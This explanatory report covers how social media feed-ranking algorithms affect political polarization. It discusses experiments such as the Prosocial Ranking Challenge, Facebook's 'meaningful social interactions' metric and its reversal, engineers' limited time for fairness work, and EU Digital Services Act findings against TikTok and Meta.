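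The team planned from the start to pool the five algorithms, so it did not do this to rescue a weak result. Pooling also makes the estimate more precise. However, the pooled estimate shows whether five well-informed attempts to reduce polarization succeed on average more than how any one algorithm performs, and a platform has to install just one.

The effect may also depend on whether people use X. Among people who had not used X in the two weeks before the rankings changed, polarization fell by only 0.015 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. But the margin of error is wide enough to include the full effect, so it is unclear from this experiment whether X use matters.

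### Why earlier experiments found nothing

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta altered the feeds of consenting users. A team led by Andy Guess of Princeton switched users to chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). Nyhan, Settle and colleagues showed people less from sources that shared their politics (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). A third experiment removed reshared posts. None of these changes detectably affected polarization, and removing reshares made people less informed about politics, as Reason's *our news feeds ourselves* (2023) notes.

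In these studies, "no effect" means roughly that any effect was smaller than 0.03 standard deviations. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's pooled result of 0.027 is compatible with their findings, since Meta's experiments could have missed an effect of that size.

The interventions also differed in kind. Daniel Gayo Avello, an expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025), thinks Piccardi's experiment directly challenges the Meta results. Walter Quattrociocchi, quoted in the same piece, thinks it helps reconcile the mixed evidence, because changing how much people see of each side often does little, while changing how much animosity they see has a measurable effect. Quattrociocchi's reading fits the details better, because Facebook's chronological feed contained fewer uncivil posts but more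 political ones, and these changes may have offset each other. The platforms and years differ too, and as Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker write in a commentary quoted in Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, "What is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok".

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer a further explanation. In the summer of 2023, they paid X users to keep to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one made opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Of those who switched, 25.2% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those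 who did not. Among people already using the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one changed none of these opinions.

The difference probably comes from whom people follow. X's algorithm showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and people who switched to it began to follow conservative activists. They would have kept seeing posts from those accounts in a chronological feed. At the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had not. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from others in ways the survey did not capture.

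If this explanation is right, a team that introduces a value-based ranking starts with follow lists that the old ranking helped shape. A test lasting a few weeks may therefore understate both the old ranking's harm and the new one's potential benefit.

Affective polarization did not change in either direction in this experiment, even where opinions did. Researchers who had measured only feelings about the parties would have concluded that X's algorithm had no political effect. A news platform that wants to inform people should test what they know, because their feelings about the parties could stay the same while their knowledge improved or got worse.

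### What would change if everyone had the new ranking

All these experiments changed the feeds of only a few thousand people. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that they therefore miss a second effect, which is that people who post learn from ranking which messages spread, and this gradually changes what is available to read. A politician with a million followers has no reason to tone down a post because some volunteers have installed a browser extension, but might do so if the whole platform demoted outrage.

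Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted the rankings, for this reason and two others. A platform could change the feeds on people's phones, where most social media use happens. Related experiments also suggest that less polarized people like and share less polarizing posts, which would improve their friends' feeds.

An invented calculation shows how much depends on these reactions. Suppose the direct effect is 1.5 degrees, and each degree of improvement leads people to post and share differently, which produces a further r degrees. The total is then

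1.5 / (1 − r)

The total is about 1.9 degrees if r is 0.2, and 3 degrees if r is 0.5. But r could also be negative, because creators might learn to satisfy the classifiers without becoming any less hostile. If r were −0.5, the total would fall to 1 degree. Stray's team found a small version of this problem before the experiment began, and dropped a "nuance" classifier that mostly responded to comment length. If a platform had ranked by that classifier, creators could have risen in the feed by padding their posts.

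Nobody has measured r for any of these rankers. A platform could estimate it by introducing the new ranking to some entire communities and not others, so that most of a person's contacts would have the same ranking. Outside researchers using a browser extension can't do this. It is reasonable to expect larger effects, but nobody has tested this.

### What the results mean for each theory

The theory that hostile posts make people dislike their opponents has the best support. Piccardi's team found that people felt colder toward their opponents when it moved such posts up their feeds, and warmer when it moved them down. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the ranker that penalised hostility reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations, compared with 0.015 for the version without penalties. Stray and colleagues take this as a hint that demoting bad content matters as well as promoting good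 content, though the difference between the two rankers is not statistically significant. Budak (2026), a co-author, discusses the penalties' reliance on toxicity scores in a lecture also titled *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. The small effects are only weak evidence against this theory, since people also encounter political hostility in many places outside their feeds.

Add News did as well on polarization. Its designers mainly wanted more factual news to make people better informed, but the estimated effect on news knowledge was slightly negative and not statistically significant. The test was crude, since it asked people to spot the false items among a handful of recent headlines. The news posts may also simply have pushed angrier posts further down the page. Adding news may be a good way to reduce polarization, but the result does not support the idea that it works by making people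 better informed.

Challenging Stereotypes was meant to work by correcting people's beliefs about the other side, but the survey did not ask how extreme or how varied they thought their opponents were. The closest question asked how far the other party's supporters approve of political violence. People's estimates rose by 0.072 standard deviations, which is the wrong direction, though not significant at the 5% level. From about 12 January, a software fault also caused the ranker to serve old posts, and this lasted through most of the final survey. The theory looks weaker after this test, but another that measured the relevant beliefs could still support it.

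Diverse Approval had the smallest effect on polarization, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.046 to a rise of 0.024, so a useful benefit and a small harm both remain possible. Its designers had not systematically validated the language model's estimates of what each party would like, so the ranker's construct validity is unknown. A platform could instead count how people who usually disagree had reacted to each post. It could also reward creators for winning over both sides, which an experiment on individual readers cannot do. The result therefore casts more doubt on this ranker than on bridging-based ranking in general.

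## Why do value projects stall or get reversed inside companies?

Platform staff can change a feed for everybody, whereas the Prosocial Ranking Challenge could change it only for people using its browser extension. But staff have to find time for the work, get it past colleagues with other targets, and keep it running after launch.

### Who works on fairness, and when

For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), Yan, Harvey and colleagues spent three weeks in 2022 interviewing 11 people who build recommenders at seven technology companies, each with more than a billion customers a year.

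Engineers first work offline. They get the legal team's approval to use the data they need, get access to it from the data team, then build and validate a model. They then release the model for testing on real users and keep monitoring and revising it. Fairness comes up at three points. While collecting data, engineers guess where unfairness might arise and write initial metrics, and the legal team tells them which personal attributes they may not use. During validation, they search by hand for odd results. The company's fairness team usually joins only after the model has gone live, and most participants could decide whether to act on its feedback.

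Many engineers struggled to define fairness. US law forbids a recommender to discriminate by race when it suggests job candidates, but no such rule covers a dating app. Engineers lacked standard methods even for meeting a legal goal, and they relied on intuition where the law set none. In a typical project, they wrote more than five new metrics. Half had trouble reusing their colleagues' metrics because the code had no explanation of what it was for. They made little use of published research, partly because they had no time to read it and partly because an untried method might damage a live system.

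Participants also knew of no standard procedure for deciding whose interests should give way. Even goals that did not conflict competed for the same working hours. The number of user groups makes this worse, since five characteristics with five categories each produce 3,125 groups. Testing every group for unfair treatment at the usual 5% significance level would flag about 156 by chance, even if the system treated everyone alike.

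All 11 practitioners spent 10% or less of their time on fairness. Building and validating models took more than half. They treated outages as emergencies, but not unfair results. Most felt neutral about getting more time for fairness because their managers judged projects by other metrics.

Communication with the fairness team was often poor. Its members used psychology terms that engineers did not know, and sometimes commented on designs that had already changed. One engineer said that if the team asked them to remove a single feature, "normally we will simply do it", but that anything laborious needed a broader discussion. A company that works this way will tend to make the easy fixes and postpone the laborious ones, regardless of which matter more. Legal teams had a much better reputation. They got involved early, and when they refused something, the engineers understood why.

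Yan and colleagues want fairness teams to join projects earlier and companies to document their metrics. They also recommend value sensitive design for settling trade-offs between groups. Value sensitive design would be hard to fit in at present, because one three-hour workshop of the kind HERMES held would take most of the time an engineer has for fairness work each week.

Eleven interviews are enough to establish that these obstacles exist at some large companies, which is all the researchers claim, but not how common the obstacles are. Even if the 11 had been a random sample, their unanimous answer about time would be compatible with as few as 76% of all engineers giving that answer. The researchers recruited through social media, direct emails and referrals. People who agree to talk about fairness probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so the average engineer may spend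 even less time on it. The researchers also interviewed only engineers. Members of the fairness teams might have said that they gave clear advice and nobody followed it.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The best-documented reversal of a value project involved a goal set by Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In January 2018 he announced that product managers would shift their focus from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research that passively consuming media was worse for well-being than interacting with other people, and said he expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall.

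*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, describes a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. In a training video, an employee cited both an "ethical duty" to users and the risk that they would leave an app that was bad for them.

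The company called its new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and scored interactions with points.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. Before any multipliers, for example, a wedding photo with 150 likes and four significant comments would get 270 points. An insulting post about immigration with 20 likes, ten angry reactions and 12 long comments from people arguing with one another would get 430.

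Tests in August 2018 made the change look like a success. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. But in surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the ranking rewarded divisive posts and pressured his staff to make them. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported on conversations with European political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the algorithm. Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new ranking favoured.

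They also proposed fixes, including removing a boost for posts that the system expected people to comment on and share as they passed along a chain of reshares. Facebook did this for civic and health content in spring 2020, after tests showed that it reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed going further. Zuckerberg was open to a test, but she wrote in a memo, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021, more than three years after the original announcement, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

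Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed and that no ranking change had caused them. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to find and limit such abuse. He explained the change in 2021 by saying that the drawbacks of engagement metrics had come to outweigh the benefits for sensitive subjects like politics.

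Some of the evidence against Facebook comes from people with a reason to blame it. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% after the change, and a political party caught posting insults can deflect criticism by blaming the algorithm. The documents show what Facebook's staff believed and what managers decided, but not how much angrier the change made the public. The 2020 experiment that removed reshared posts found no effect on polarization, but it could not test whether publishers and parties would post differently if reshares counted for less.

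### Where the chain broke

Facebook's Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) metric was meant to promote well-being, through the concept of interaction with people one is close to. That concept was a reasonable interpretation of well-being, and one internal memo supports it, reporting that users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But the metric measured the concept poorly. It counted how much people interacted, with some allowance for who they were, and could not distinguish comforting a friend from insulting a stranger. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, it lacked discriminant validity, because it also measured conflict. Publishers then learned to produce what it rewarded, as Goodhart's law would predict.

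Teams can repair a bad metric, and Facebook's monitoring gave them an early warning. The second failure was organisational, because managers judged proposed repairs by their effect on MSI, the metric that needed repairing. If an angry comment earns 30 points, almost any change that prevents angry comments will lower the total. Managers were in effect using MSI as a guardrail, which protected its flaws as well as its goal.

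The project's two motives made this harder to notice. The change had worked for those who wanted to stop the decline in comments, but the surveys from summer 2018 gave those who wanted people to feel better a reason to reconsider it within months. Because one number represented both aims, managers could keep improving that number without deciding which aim to give up.

### Why engagement usually wins

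A platform records every click and comment automatically, so a manager can see within days how a ranking change affects engagement. The manager also has a fair idea of what that effect is worth, because the platform sells its users' attention to advertisers. Advertising on Facebook and Instagram brought in nearly all of their parent company's $86 billion revenue in 2020.

Evidence about values takes much longer to collect and contains more noise. By a common rule of thumb, a survey that compares two groups needs about

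n = 16 / d²

answers from each group, where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level. An effect on polarization of 0.03, close to what the five prosocial rankers achieved on average, would take about 17,800 answers per group. If one person in a hundred responds, the platform has to ask nearly 1.8 million people in each group, after waiting months for the effect to develop. A company with three billion users can afford this for a major decision, but not for each small change its engineers want to launch. Most changes will go ahead on engagement figures alone.

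Values also tend to lack an owner with the power to stop a launch. At Facebook, a team responsible for content quality needed approval from executives who were also responsible for engagement. The engineers in the 2022 interviews could overrule their fairness teams. An internal advocate can help a project through one negotiation but may have changed jobs by the next. Earlier research cited by Yan and colleagues also found that some organisations avoid checking for unfairness where no law requires it, because a documented problem could increase their legal liability.

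This can happen even when executives are not cynical. Facebook accepted a fall in time spent, which Zuckerberg argued would be good for the business in the long run. Value projects seem safest when they also help the business, as reducing clickbait did at Facebook and increasing variety did at Pinterest. But they will not always do so. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the ranker that penalised hostility raised time spent on X but lowered it on Facebook and Reddit, so the same project could look profitable at one company and costly at another.

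### What the Digital Services Act requires

A law might succeed where a fairness team fails, because engineers do what their legal teams tell them. The EU's Digital Services Act is the most ambitious attempt so far. It entered into force in November 2022, and in April 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, named the first 17 platforms and two search engines subject to its strictest rules. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU (Lacourt, 2023, *DSA*).

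Besides offering an option without profiling, these companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including risks from their recommenders, and take reasonable and effective measures against them. They therefore can't choose not to look for problems. But they write the assessments themselves, and the Act doesn't specify how to measure well-being or how much weight to give it in the ranking score.

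If the Commission suspects a breach, it investigates and publishes preliminary findings, which the company can contest. A final decision can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In February 2026, Peers (2026) discussed the first non-compliance decision, but most of the Commission's action on feeds and their design came later that year, as preliminary findings.

| 2026 | Service | Subject of the preliminary findings |
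|---|---|---|
| February | TikTok | Addictive design features |
| July | TikTok | Protection of minors' accounts |
| July | Facebook and Instagram | Addictive design, including autoplay and infinite scroll |
| 6 November | TikTok | The recommender behind the "For You" feed |
| 3 December | Facebook and Instagram | Scam advertisements |

The December case shows that an assessment may achieve little by itself. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements, but the risk remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual reports.

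### The case against TikTok's feed

Officials told Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, that the November findings are the first in which EU regulators have directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based ranking. The Commission objects that the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed shows them, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules. One video about what someone eats in a day may do no harm, but several hundred in a row might, especially to a young person with an eating disorder. Like diversity, the harm is therefore a property of the whole list, so moderators who review videos one at a time will miss it.

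The Commission analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and obtained internal documents. Officials said they did not need the exact algorithm. They found that TikTok had noted some of these risks in its own assessments but had not analysed them properly, and that its remedies were weak. For example, refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and the "not interested" button stopped working after a while.

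TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gave users direct control over what they see (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences, stop relying on viewing time, and make its controls easier to find. These changes would reduce the influence of the impulsive self that Kleinberg and his co-authors describe, but they would not protect users who explicitly ask for videos that harm them.

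Martin also recounts a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review. TikTok had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Nobody can know whether the changes would have helped him. Platforms need control groups to test whether a remedy works, and Facebook learned the long-run effect of its quality terms only by keeping one for two years. But a team that has good reason to think a change prevents serious harm should set a much earlier end date for the comparison.

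### How much pressure the law adds

The prospect of a large fine can change a launch decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, puts the maximum for Meta at about $12 billion, based on turnover of roughly $201 billion in 2025. Suppose a safer ranking reduces engagement by 0.6%, as in the news recommender example, and revenue falls in proportion. Meta would lose about $1.2 billion a year, the same as the expected cost of a 10% chance of the maximum fine. Waiting may still look cheaper if managers think a fine is less likely than that or expect it to be far below the maximum. The TikTok investigation took more than two years to reach preliminary findings on the feed.

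The law also has to be clear enough for engineers to act on. They respected their legal teams for giving clear instructions, but a duty to take "effective" measures against risks to well-being is closer to the vague advice they got from fairness teams. The Commission has also kept its specific testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them. This is sensible, but even a company that sincerely wants to comply cannot run the regulator's test on a new ranking before launching it.

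A more precise rule would be easier to follow, but also easier to satisfy without changing much. In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. The proposal still needs the support of the European Parliament and the member states (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). Its effect will depend largely on how the final text treats the word "solely". A platform that ranks content by E + λV could set λ at 0.001 and no longer rely on engagement alone, yet hardly any child would see a different feed. Regulators could prevent this by requiring evidence of a change in what children see, but they would then need a way to measure that change and would face the same difficulties that platform teams face now.

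### Australia's chronological default

Australia's government is moving ahead with a simpler plan, which would make chronological feeds the default and algorithmic feeds opt-in. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, suggests that this could reduce the rage-bait people see, and that if they also spent less time scrolling, society might benefit even though the platforms would lose money. A default affects far more people than a switch in the settings, which few people touch. It is also much easier for a regulator to check whether posts appear in chronological order than whether a ranking serves well-being.

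Platforms object that people say they prefer a chronological feed but use it less when they get one. This objection is weak if the aim is to reduce compulsive use. A stronger objection is that sorting by time also removes the parts of a ranking formula that account for quality, which may be why untrustworthy content became more common in Facebook's chronological test. Australia could instead require a default feed that keeps those parts and drops engagement predictions, but officials would then have to decide which measures of quality a platform may use.
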